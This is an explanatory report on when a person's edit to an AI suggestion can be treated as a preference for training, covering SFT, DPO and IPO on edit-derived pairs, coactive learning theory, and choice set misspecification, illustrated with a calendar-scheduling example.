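# When a human's edit to an AI suggestion counts as a preference

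## What does it mean to treat an edit as a preference?

People often change what an AI system proposes. A manager rewrites a drafted email before sending it, or an operator takes over from a robot that is reaching for the wrong object. This report calls both the altered text and the different action "edits". Developers can store edits and train on them, often assuming that the person preferred their own version to the system's. They turn each edit into an edit-derived pair, a training example that marks the person's version as chosen and the system's suggestion as rejected. Whether the assumption holds depends on facts about the person and the situation that the stored data may not contain.

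Suppose an assistant with access to a user's calendar proposes a call with a client on Tuesday at 3 pm, and the user sends the client an invitation for Thursday at 10 am. The user may have moved the call because they like to hold calls in the morning. They may have written the invitation without ever opening the suggestion. Or they may have read the suggestion and had no objection to it, but then received a message from the client cancelling Tuesday. In a different case, the user keeps the assistant's slot and only changes "3 pm" to "15:00".

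In the first three versions, the software may well store the same record: a request, a suggestion for Tuesday afternoon and an invitation for Thursday morning. A developer who turns that record into an edit-derived pair trains the assistant to favour Thursday morning over Tuesday afternoon in all three versions, but has good grounds to do so in only one.

Companies and researchers already learn from such records. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train its models on interaction data from users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out. Those data include outputs that users accepted or modified, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*. *Promptile* (2026), a research system that suggests reusable fragments for prompts, records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises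 each one and adjusts its later recommendations. Assistants that learn from their users date back at least to the one described in *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994).

### The stored record and three ways to train on it

The record has three parts: the context $x$ (the user's request and any other information the assistant had, such as the calendar), the suggestion $y$, and the person's version $y'$. If the person changes nothing, then $y' = y$.

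*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) began the current language-model work on such records by proposing PRELUDE, a framework for writing assistants. In each round, the assistant writes a response and the user edits it. The aim is to keep the total size of the edits low over many rounds. In the paper's method, a language model reads each substantial edit and writes a short description of the preference behind it, such as "bullet points". The method then adds descriptions from similar past contexts to the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

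Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, start from the same record and ask how to retrain the model on it. The simplest of their three options is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given target outputs. The developer takes the person's version as the target and looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i),$$

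where $n$ is the number of records and $\pi(y' \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the text $y'$ in the context $x$. The suggestion does not appear in the formula. In the running example the model learns to answer such a request with Thursday at 10 am, and nobody has to claim that the user rejected Tuesday. The weak point, as Misra and colleagues note, is that users may improve a response only part of the way, and the model then learns to imitate a half-finished correction.

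A developer can instead keep both texts and train the model to prefer $y'$ to $y$. Only this use requires the edit to be a preference.

The remaining option treats the size of the edit as a quantity to minimize. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The developer fits a model that predicts this distance from the context and the suggestion, then uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to find suggestions with a low predicted distance. If words are the unit, turning "Call on Tuesday at 3 pm" into "Call on Thursday at 10 am" takes three substitutions, so the distance is 3. Turning it into "Call on Tuesday at 15:00" takes one substitution and one deletion, so the distance is 2, although only the notation has changed.

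The choice among these uses can matter a lot even with the same records. Misra and colleagues compared SFT and preference training, leaving out the cost option because it was hard to implement. A language model played the user, and they measured how much it still had to edit, as edit distance per word of the response. On email writing, with a user who enforced all its preferences, the untrained model scored 0.51, SFT 0.42 and preference training 0.34. On summarisation, SFT cut the figure from 0.95 to 0.54, while preference training raised it to 1.08. Adding the two objectives together brought it down to 0.21.

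### From values to a training signal

To learn from a pair, a developer needs some assumption about how people's choices relate to what they value. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one option rises smoothly with its advantage in value. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

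Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $r(x,y)$ is how much the person values output $y$ in context $x$. Nobody observes this value directly. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ increases from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $z = 0$.

If Thursday at 10 am has a value of 2 and Tuesday at 3 pm has a value of 1, the probability that the user prefers Thursday is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. Under this model, a user who values Thursday more would still pick Tuesday about one time in four. A gap of 3 instead of 1 raises the probability to 0.95. Only the gap matters, so values of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. If a user does not care whether the assistant writes "3 pm" or "15:00", both have the same value and the probability is one half, so a label on that pair would be random.

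Developers used to fit a separate model of $r$ to people's choices and then train the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate model. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the same goal, which is to raise the value of the outputs without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The model that best meets this goal gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back. Solving for the value gives

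$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the context alone. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two values matters, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and what remains is the DPO loss (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the same route to it):

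$$\ell(x,y_w,y_l) = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

This is the loss $\ell$ on one pair, where $y_w$ is the chosen output and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The quantity $h(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how much more probable an output is under $\pi_\theta$, the model in training with weights $\theta$, than under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When a pair comes from an edit, $y_w$ is the person's version $y'$ and $y_l$ is the suggestion $y$.

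At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model, so $h$ is zero for both outputs and the loss on the pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the Thursday invitation and halves that of the Tuesday one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.5 \times (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.69$, $\sigma$ becomes two thirds, and the loss falls to about 0.41. Half of the increase in the expression came from making Tuesday at 3 pm less likely, which the developer has reason to do only if the user turned Tuesday down. Rafailov and colleagues also show that DPO gives a pair more weight when the model's current ranking contradicts the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but when it is wrong, a model that had correctly learned to suggest Tuesday gets a harder push away from it.

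### How an edit differs from an ordinary comparison

In the usual procedure, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, a model writes two answers to one prompt, and a human labeller sees them side by side and picks whichever they prefer.

The user in the running example needed a call with a client and arranged one, without being asked to compare anything. Misra and colleagues count this as a strength because users have a stake in their own task, so their edits should be of reasonable quality, while developers must hire annotators and check their work. This is a fair reason to trust the Thursday invitation, but it doesn't establish that the user considered Tuesday at all. Gao and colleagues more cautiously describe edits as implicit feedback that can support several interpretations.

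An edit also differs from comparison data in that the person writes one of the two options in response to the model's, whereas in comparison data the model usually writes both. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) built an earlier theory on this arrangement. Its core assumption is that the user's version is more useful to the user than the system's, though not necessarily the best possible, and it allows for violations. In one of its examples, a service recommends movie A, but the user browses the collection and rents movie B. For language models, Misra and colleagues prove that edits can still follow the Bradley–Terry model under a particular assumption about how users edit.

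A labeller may prefer either of two answers, but in a pair made from an edit, the person's version is always marked as preferred. When a user likes a suggestion and leaves it alone, both texts in the pair are identical. The two terms in the DPO loss are then equal whatever the model does, so the loss stays at $\log 2$ and the pair does not change the weights. Suggestions that people were content with therefore have no effect on preference training, and the person's version is preferred in every pair that does.

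Work on robots gives some reason to doubt that the human's choice is always better. *POLAR* (2022), a set of learning algorithms for robotics, treats an action the user suggests as an implicit preference over the robot's own, but recommends assuming more noise in it than in a preference the user was asked for. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and stepped in when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. Judged by a reference function for each task, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, whereas edit-derived pairs would have marked it as better in all of them. These were moment-to-moment movements of a robot arm, and people are surely better at choosing a time for their own phone call, but a model trained on a dataset that always marks the human's choice as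 better has no counterexamples from which to learn when that choice is wrong.

### Three conditions

An edit is good evidence that a person prefers their version to the suggestion when three conditions hold. First, the person must have seen and considered the suggestion before acting (visibility). Second, both versions must be options for the same decision, with the same situation, goal and information (comparability). Third, the versions must differ in something the person cares about (meaningful difference). Researchers have studied these conditions in separate literatures, and combining them into a single test is a synthesis of that work, not an established standard.

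The user who moved the call because they like mornings meets all three conditions. The user who never opened the suggestion does not meet the visibility condition. The options that user actually considered, called the choice set, may never have included Tuesday at 3 pm, so the invitation doesn't show what they would have thought of that time.

The two times in the cancelled Tuesday example aren't comparable, because Tuesday was free when the assistant proposed one but not when the user picked the other. DPO also requires both outputs to belong to the same context, because $Z(x)$ cancels only if they do. If the user acted in a new context $x'$, the formula would include the extra term $\beta \log Z(x') - \beta \log Z(x)$, which is generally not zero.

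The change to "15:00" fails the condition of meaningful difference if the user is indifferent to notation, but some users do care about it. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for organising seminars that turns its user's edits into standing policies and email templates. In the paper's worked example, the organiser corrects the date format in one invitation, and the assistant applies the correction to the next. A developer can use the "15:00" edit to learn how a user writes times, but not when the user likes to meet.

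A broken condition harms some training uses more than others. If the user never saw the suggestion, SFT is still reasonable, since the user did answer the request with Thursday at 10 am. Preference training is not, and edit distance is meaningless too, because nobody worked to turn one text into the other. The cancellation is worse because, unless the developer adds it to the stored context, all three uses teach the assistant something false about an ordinary week.

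Much of the evidence that models can learn from edits comes from settings where the conditions hold by design. For PRELUDE, Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the user and gave it a hidden preference for each kind of document. The simulated user first checks whether the response satisfies that preference and rewrites it only if it does not. They added this check because GPT-4, when only told to edit, changed the text every time, even when nothing was wrong with it. A user like this reads every suggestion, works from the same document as the assistant, and changes only what it has a reason to change. The experiments can therefore show that a method learns from valid edits, but not how many edits by real people are valid. Misra and colleagues, who also simulated their users, name a human study as future work.

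With real people, a developer has to build the conditions into how the data are collected. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm. The operator wears a headset that draws the robot's next 30 planned steps in the air around it, and takes control if the plan looks wrong. While the operator steers, the robot keeps computing and displaying new plans. The system pairs each displayed plan with the 30 steps the robot carried out from the same physical position, so both cover the same stretch of time. When the operator lets go, the system counts the plan then on display as accepted and does not use it as a rejected example. The system still has to infer rejection, because the operator never marks a plan as bad. Also, if the operator lets go before the 30 steps are up, the last steps of a "human" sequence can come from the robot.

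Jiang and colleagues also collected corrections without the headset, so the operator could see the robot but not its plans, and ran the same preference training on both sets. After training on corrections made with the preview, the robot folded a towel in 68% of 25 trials, compared with 36% after training on those made without it. It also did better on the other three tasks. Seeing the plans may explain the difference, but operators with the preview also stepped in earlier, before the robot had gone wrong, and their corrections included less recovery from mistakes. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing the suggestion from the effect of acting sooner.

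## Why should the edited version count as the better one?

People who rewrite a sentence usually think they can improve it, so they have judged that it could be better before they write the new version. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about translation, where people commonly correct machine output before publishing it. The paper argues that a translator's corrected version, called a post-edit, is a reliable preference "by construction".

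Berger and colleagues contrast this with ordinary labelling, where the labeller judges two translations only after both exist. This is hard when one is more fluent and the other more faithful to the source, since the labeller must decide which quality matters more. They cite a 2018 study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, who found that people agreed less when ranking pairs of translations than when rating translations on a five-point scale. A post-editor can often avoid the trade-off by keeping the fluent wording and correcting any mistranslated terms.

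The argument suits post-editing particularly well because the translator must read the machine's sentence to correct it, and the two versions are comparable, since both translate the same source. It applies less easily to someone sending a calendar invitation, who may not have intended to improve anything. Even for a translator, the argument establishes only what the person was trying to do, and some changes will fail or make no difference.

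### Training on post-edits

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets of triples, each with an English source sentence, a machine translation and its post-edit. The German set had 7,000 training triples from Wikipedia, and the Russian set had 9,290 from the localisation of Microsoft Office. Editors had left 6.4% of the German translations and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged. Unchanged translations contribute nothing to preference training, so the Russian set, though larger, had fewer usable pairs (4,027) than the German set (6,552).

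DPO has a drawback with data of this kind. Its loss falls whenever the gap between the chosen and the rejected output widens, and because a post-edit pair always points the same way, no opposing label ever limits the gap. Berger and colleagues therefore used identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap. With $h$ defined as in the DPO loss, one pair contributes

$$\Big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

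so the loss rises again once the gap exceeds $1/(2\beta)$. They set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the target gap 5.

They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, in several ways and scored its translations with XCOMET-XL, a neural model that rates translation quality. Higher scores are better.

| | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translations in the dataset | 92.78 | 93.07 |
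| Post-edits in the dataset | 95.55 | 95.29 |
| Tower-Base before training | 94.33 | 85.50 |
| SFT on the post-edits | 95.63 | 95.29 |
| IPO | 95.87 | 89.65 |
| SFT and IPO losses added together | 95.67 | 95.55 |
| SFT, then IPO | 95.87 | 95.62 |
| SFT, then the two losses together | 95.91 | 95.85 |

The post-edits score two to three points higher than the machine translations on average, which supports the argument overall but doesn't show that any particular edit is better. SFT followed by a form of preference training did best in both languages, while preference training alone did badly in Russian. Tower-Base often translated the instruction instead of the source text. Preference training mainly reorders outputs that a model is already likely to produce, so it could not teach Tower-Base the task from scratch.

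After SFT, the rejected translations added 0.3 points in German and 0.6 in Russian. Both gains were statistically significant but small. A method that began with SFT also scored best in both languages on MetricX, another neural metric, but no human graded the outputs.

The second stage helps because training on a post-edit with SFT also makes the machine translation more likely, since the two share most of their words. In Russian, Tower-Base gave the post-edit a higher probability than the machine translation in 59.5% of the edited test pairs. SFT lowered this to 57.2%, and the best two-stage method raised it to 68.4%. That model still gave the machine translation the higher probability in almost a third of the pairs, although the translations came from other systems, not Tower-Base.

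### Why a slight improvement suffices

A professional post-editor works towards a sentence fit for publication. Someone fixing an email may stop as soon as it is good enough, and coactive learning, the theory that Shivaswamy and Joachims developed in 2012, covers this case. In round $t$, let $y_t$ be the suggestion, $y'_t$ the user's version and $y^*_t$ the best possible output. The user's feedback is *α-informative* if

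$$r(x_t,y'_t) - r(x_t,y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[r(x_t,y^*_t) - r(x_t,y_t)\big] - \xi_t .$$

The number $\alpha$, greater than 0 and at most 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the edit should achieve. The slack $\xi_t \ge 0$ is the amount by which the edit falls short. If Tuesday at 3 pm is worth 1, Thursday at 10 am is worth 2 and the best slot in the week is worth 5, the user who moves the call to Thursday gains 1 out of a possible 4. That edit satisfies the condition with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no slack. If the user had picked a slot worth 0.5, the slack would be 1.5 for the same $\alpha$.

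The goal is to keep the system's average regret low, where regret is the difference in value between the best output and the one the system proposed. This is difficult because the system never receives these values, only the user's choice between two outputs.

Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that value is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = w_* \cdot \phi(x,y)$. For the calendar assistant, the features in $\phi$ might record the day and whether the call falls in the morning, and the weights in $w_*$ describe how much the user cares about each. The system keeps its own estimate $w_t$ of the weights, starting from zero, and proposes the output that scores highest under it. After each edit it applies the update

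$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,y'_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t).$$

When the user moves the call, the weights for "Thursday" and "morning" go up, and those for "Tuesday" and "afternoon" go down.

The proof that this works compares the length of the estimate with the dot product $w_{T+1} \cdot w_*$, which equals the total improvement from the user's edits. The system proposed $y_t$ because it scored highest, so the user's version scored no higher, and the update cannot point in the direction of the current estimate. If no feature vector is longer than $R$, the estimate's length is therefore at most $2R\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. The dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so the total improvement is at most $2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{T}$.

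This means that the user finds less and less to improve per round. Since each edit captures at least a share $\alpha$ of what was available, apart from the slack, the available improvement must shrink too:

$$\text{average regret} \;\le\; \frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t .$$

Suppose $R\lVert w_*\rVert = 1$ and there is no slack. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.02 if the user always supplies the best output and 0.08 if each edit achieves only a quarter of the possible improvement. With the smaller improvements, reaching 0.02 takes 16 times as many rounds, but the bound still goes to zero. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no method can do better than a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ in general, even with perfect feedback.

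But if edits keep falling short by 0.05 on average, the second term, which comes from the slack, stays at $0.05/0.25 = 0.2$ however long the system learns. Any edit fits the definition if the slack is large enough, even an invitation the user wrote without opening the suggestion. The theorem therefore limits the damage from bad edits but does not estimate how many there are.

In simulations, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 raised the regret by much less than the factor of ten in the bound, because many simulated edits were better than they had to be. For evidence from real people, Shivaswamy and Joachims used a study in which 16 students answered questions with Google. They built each student's improved ranking by moving every result the student had clicked to the top, and five assessors separately ranked the results by relevance. The inferred ranking was better than the original on about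 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. On most of the rest, the two rankings were identical. The inferences remained accurate even for students whose results the experimenters had put in reverse order. A click is a much simpler act than an edit, but the relevance judgements in this study came from people other than the student whose preference was being inferred.

Shivaswamy and Joachims stress in the longer journal version, *Coactive Learning* (2015), that systems can infer such feedback in large quantities from ordinary behaviour. The user need not improve the output every time, because the same kind of bound holds for the expected regret if edits are α-informative on average over what the user might do. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) proves a version of this for people who correct a robot's trajectories.

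The guarantee depends on the system having access to every feature the user cares about, as *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points out. An assistant with no feature for the time of day would learn from the running example that the user likes Thursdays. The paper lets users criticise a suggestion as well as improve it, so that the system can pick up features it lacks. The guarantee also depends on the weighted sum. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) fits coactive learning into a general method for learning from corrections to robots. The general method's bound includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing, and the paper recovers the useful bound only for the weighted sum.

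The 2012 theorem does not directly apply to large language models, because they are not weighted sums of fixed features. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory for this case and an algorithm called CoRLL. It keeps the core idea that an edit only has to improve on the AI's suggestion. In the paper's experiments, CoRLL was effective even when the feedback was weak and noisy.

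### From edits to the Bradley–Terry model

DPO's loss assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which is a more specific requirement than that edits improve the text. Misra and colleagues derive that model from a different assumption. They were not aware of any earlier theory of edits.

They describe the user by a probability $q(y' \mid x, y)$, the chance that someone who receives $y$ in context $x$ ends up with $y'$. The expected edit distance $c(x,y)$ is the average amount of editing that $y$ would receive. The ideal model $\pi_\star$ keeps this cost low without moving far from the reference model:

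$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} .$$

This is the solution that underlies DPO, with $-c$ in the place of the value $r$. A text is therefore valuable, in this theory, to the extent that people leave it alone. The assumption about users is the *balance equation*:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)} .$$

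Now take all the records in which the two texts are $y$ and $y'$. Such a record can arise in two ways. The model may suggest $y$ and the user change it to $y'$, which happens with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y)$ and gives a label in favour of $y'$. Or the model may suggest $y'$ and the user change it to $y$, with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, y')$ and the opposite label. The share of labels that favour $y'$ is

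$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x,y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, q(y \mid x,y')} .$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives

$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \cdot \dfrac{q(y \mid x,y')}{q(y' \mid x,y)}} .$$

By the balance equation and the formula for $\pi_\star$, the last fraction equals

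$$\frac{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\, e^{-[c(x,y) - c(x,y')]/\beta} .$$

The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves the Bradley–Terry form:

$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

The paper's main text omits the division by $\beta$ from this result, but the proof in its appendix includes it, and the algebra requires it. With the division, the loss that recovers $\pi_\star$ is the DPO loss without its multiplier $\beta$. Misra and colleagues analyse that version, but their experiments use the ordinary DPO loss.

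Suppose an assistant proposes Tuesday at 3 pm in 600 out of 1,000 requests and Thursday at 10 am in 200. The user changes Tuesday to Thursday half of the time and Thursday to Tuesday 5% of the time, and makes no other edits to either proposal. That produces 300 records favouring Thursday and 10 favouring Tuesday, so Thursday's share is 97%. The edit distance between the two texts is 3, so the expected edit distance is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ for Tuesday and $0.05 \times 3 = 0.15$ for Thursday. With $\beta \approx 0.40$, the balance equation holds and the formula gives the same 97%. Without the division by $\beta$, it would give 79%.

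### What the balance equation asks of a user

If a user is ten times as likely to change a suggested Tuesday to Thursday as a suggested Thursday to Tuesday, the ideal assistant for that user must propose Thursday ten times as often as Tuesday. The same $\beta$ has to make this true for every pair of texts in every context.

The balance equation implies that people must sometimes undo their own improvements. If a user always changes "3 pm" to "15:00" and never the other way round, the left side of the equation has a zero in the denominator while the right side is finite. Corrections of plain errors are like this, since hardly anyone turns a correct translation into a wrong one on purpose. The equation therefore fails in some of the cases where the argument from the editor's purpose is strongest. The labels in those cases are still right, but they are more consistent than the Bradley–Terry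 model allows for any finite gap in value. Berger and colleagues used IPO because post-edits have this consistency. Coactive learning still works with such a user.

The equation also ties the user's editing habits to how often the model proposes each option. Suppose a user has no preference between the two times but moves the call one time in ten, in either direction, because of whatever else is going on that day. If the assistant proposes Tuesday in 900 requests and Thursday in 100, the records will contain 90 moves to Thursday and 10 moves to Tuesday. A developer would infer a strong preference for Thursday that does not exist, only because the user had more chances to change Tuesday suggestions. The balance equation rules this out by requiring the indifferent user to be nine times as likely to change a Thursday suggestion as a Tuesday one, which offsets the model's habit. Real people have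 no reason to behave that way, and most do not know how often a model proposes each option.

The equation also doesn't require the user to read the suggestion. Misra and colleagues show that their assumption can hold with an example in which the user's final text has the same distribution whatever the model proposed. For instance, if the model proposes each of four slots equally often, the user might end up with Thursday morning 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, regardless of the suggestion. Someone who never opened the suggestions would behave the same way. The resulting labels correctly show that this person writes "Thursday" more often than "Tuesday", but they don't reflect a judgment of any particular suggestion.

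### Strong and weak users

Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the suggestion, the user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of replacing it with the best possible response. Together with the balance equation, this implies that one round of editing reduces the distance between the distribution of texts and the ideal by at least a fraction $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the model's outputs start at a distance of 0.5 from the ideal, the edited texts are at a distance of at most 0.4.

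SFT trains the model to imitate partial corrections, so the model keeps the distance that those corrections leave. More records of the same kind do not remove this distance, but a developer can reduce it further by collecting new edits of the retrained model's output and training again. The guarantee for DPO does not depend on $\gamma$, but it requires that the balance equation hold and that the data cover the kinds of text the trained model might write. The theory therefore predicts that partial edits will harm SFT more than DPO.

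Misra and colleagues tested this in the experiment described earlier, in which the language model Qwen3 32B played two kinds of user. Each user had a hidden list of preferences for a document, such as "second person narrative" and "brief". The strong user edited the response to satisfy the whole list, while the weak user picked only some of the preferences to satisfy each time. Both would be content with the same ideal response, but the weak user moves towards it more slowly. The assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails from one kind of user. Misra and colleagues then measured the average edit cost per word, where lower is better, over 200 new tasks, always with the strong user.

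| Training method | Summaries, strong-user data | Summaries, weak-user data | Emails, strong-user data | Emails, weak-user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

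The prediction about SFT held on summaries, where weak-user data removed nearly all of its benefit. On emails, DPO did equally well with either kind of data and better than SFT with both. On weak-user summaries, the difference between SFT and DPO is less clear than the scores of 0.93 and 0.83 suggest. SFT's results had a spread of 0.19 over three runs, and when Llama 3.3 70B played the user at test time, SFT scored 0.77 and DPO 0.78.

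The theory does not explain why DPO made summaries worse than no training when the data came from the strong user. An edit cost above 1 means the user made more changes than the response had words. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off such repetition in every method's outputs before scoring them.

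Like the simulated user of Gao and colleagues, these users always read the response and keep to the task, so the experiment does not test visibility or comparability. It does not test the balance equation either, because Misra and colleagues do not report how often their users would reverse an edit. A user who follows a fixed list of preferences probably would not reverse an edit often. If so, DPO did well on emails even though the theorem's conditions did not hold.

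Adding the two losses gave by far the lowest costs on summaries. Similarly, Berger and colleagues found that post-edits improved translation most when used both as targets and as preferences. On emails from the weak user, however, the combination was no better than the untrained model, while DPO alone reduced the cost by about a third. Misra and colleagues suspect that they gave the SFT loss the wrong weight.

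Their other way of combining the methods avoids choosing a weight for each new group of users. It keeps the separately trained models and, for each new task, uses the one with the lowest average cost so far, after an adjustment that favors models it has rarely tried. Across the four settings, this procedure and adding the losses were each at most 0.16 worse than the best method, while SFT was up to 0.58 worse and DPO up to 0.87 worse.

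## Did the person see the suggestion?

If the user never opened the assistant's message and thought only of Thursday at 10 am, we can't tell from the invitation whether they prefer that time to Tuesday at 3 pm. Someone with only one option in mind will choose it whatever they value.

The Bradley–Terry model leads to the same conclusion once it covers choice sets of any size. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use this general form for robots that infer what people want from what they do. If $C$ is the choice set and $r$ again stands for value, the probability that the person picks $y'$ is

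$$P(y' \mid x, C) = \frac{e^{r(x,y')}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{r(x,c)}} .$$

Their version also has a factor for how reliably people pick the better option, which makes no difference here. When $C$ contains only $y$ and $y'$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. When $C$ contains only $y'$, the numerator and the denominator are equal, so the probability is 1 for every $r$.

Suppose a developer thinks a user is equally likely to value Thursday one point more than Tuesday or one point less. A user who considers both times chooses Thursday with probability 0.73 if they favour Thursday and 0.27 if they favour Tuesday. By Bayes' rule, a developer who sees this user choose Thursday should be 73% confident that they favour it. A user who considers only Thursday chooses it whichever day they favour, so the developer should stay at 50%. After five such choices, a developer who wrongly assumes that the user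 considered both times would be 99% confident, while the correct figure would still be 50%.

Most people consider more than one time for a call. A user who looks at their own calendar might compare Thursday at 10 am with Wednesday at 4 pm, and their choice would then reveal something about how they value mornings and afternoons. It may also help predict what they would think of Tuesday at 3 pm, if the developer assumes that they value mornings equally on every day. But that prediction is based on a comparison between Thursday and Wednesday, and the Wednesday option does not appear in the record.

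The user may also have thought of Tuesday at 3 pm unprompted and decided against it, in which case the label would be right even though they never saw the suggestion. That can easily happen when there are only a handful of calendar slots. It hardly ever happens with a drafted email, because a person is very unlikely to come up with the same draft on their own and then reject it. For longer texts, the person therefore has to have read the suggestion for the label to be right.

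### When the developer assumes the wrong options

Freedman and colleagues call this kind of error *choice set misspecification*. In their example, a supermarket stocks two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

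The paper sorts such errors by how the set of options the robot assumes compares with the set the person actually considered, and by which of these sets contain the best option. The table also gives the average regret for each class in the paper's experiments, which is the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set.

| Assumed set compared with the real one | Best option is in both sets | Best option is only in the assumed set |
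|---|---|---|
| Lacks some of the person's options | A1: 0.04 | impossible |
| Contains all the person's options and more | A2: −0.04 | B2: 0.228 |
| Lacks some of the person's options and adds others | A3: −0.001 | B3: 2.059 |

Freedman and colleagues leave out the case in which only the person's real set contains the best option. The person would choose that option, and the robot would detect at once that its assumption was wrong.

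The experiments took place in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares. A robot has up to 35 steps to get from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right, across squares with varying amounts of lava. Its reward is a weighted sum of how much lava it touches, whether it reaches the goal and how many steps it takes. The robot is given the weight for the goal and infers the other two from a single demonstration, in which a simulated person takes the best path in their set. It makes the inference twice, once with the real set and once with the wrong one, and acts on each result. The researchers drew six random pairs of sets for each class in each grid, which gave 24 comparisons per class.

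The median regret was zero in every class, so assuming the wrong set usually made no difference to what the robot did. B3 had a high average because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In one B3 example, the person had only two poor paths to choose from and demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. Every other path in the robot's assumed set was shorter and touched less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long path through lava, the opposite of the truth. This happens when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set.

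Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets don't realistically represent human attention, so they also built a fifth grid around a plausible bias. In this grid, the person considers only paths that end at the goal, because most people think of a goal as the place to stop. The person therefore overlooks a path that avoids the lava altogether, and the robot infers that they rejected it. The regret was 0.666, although the robot's assumption was wrong about only one path.

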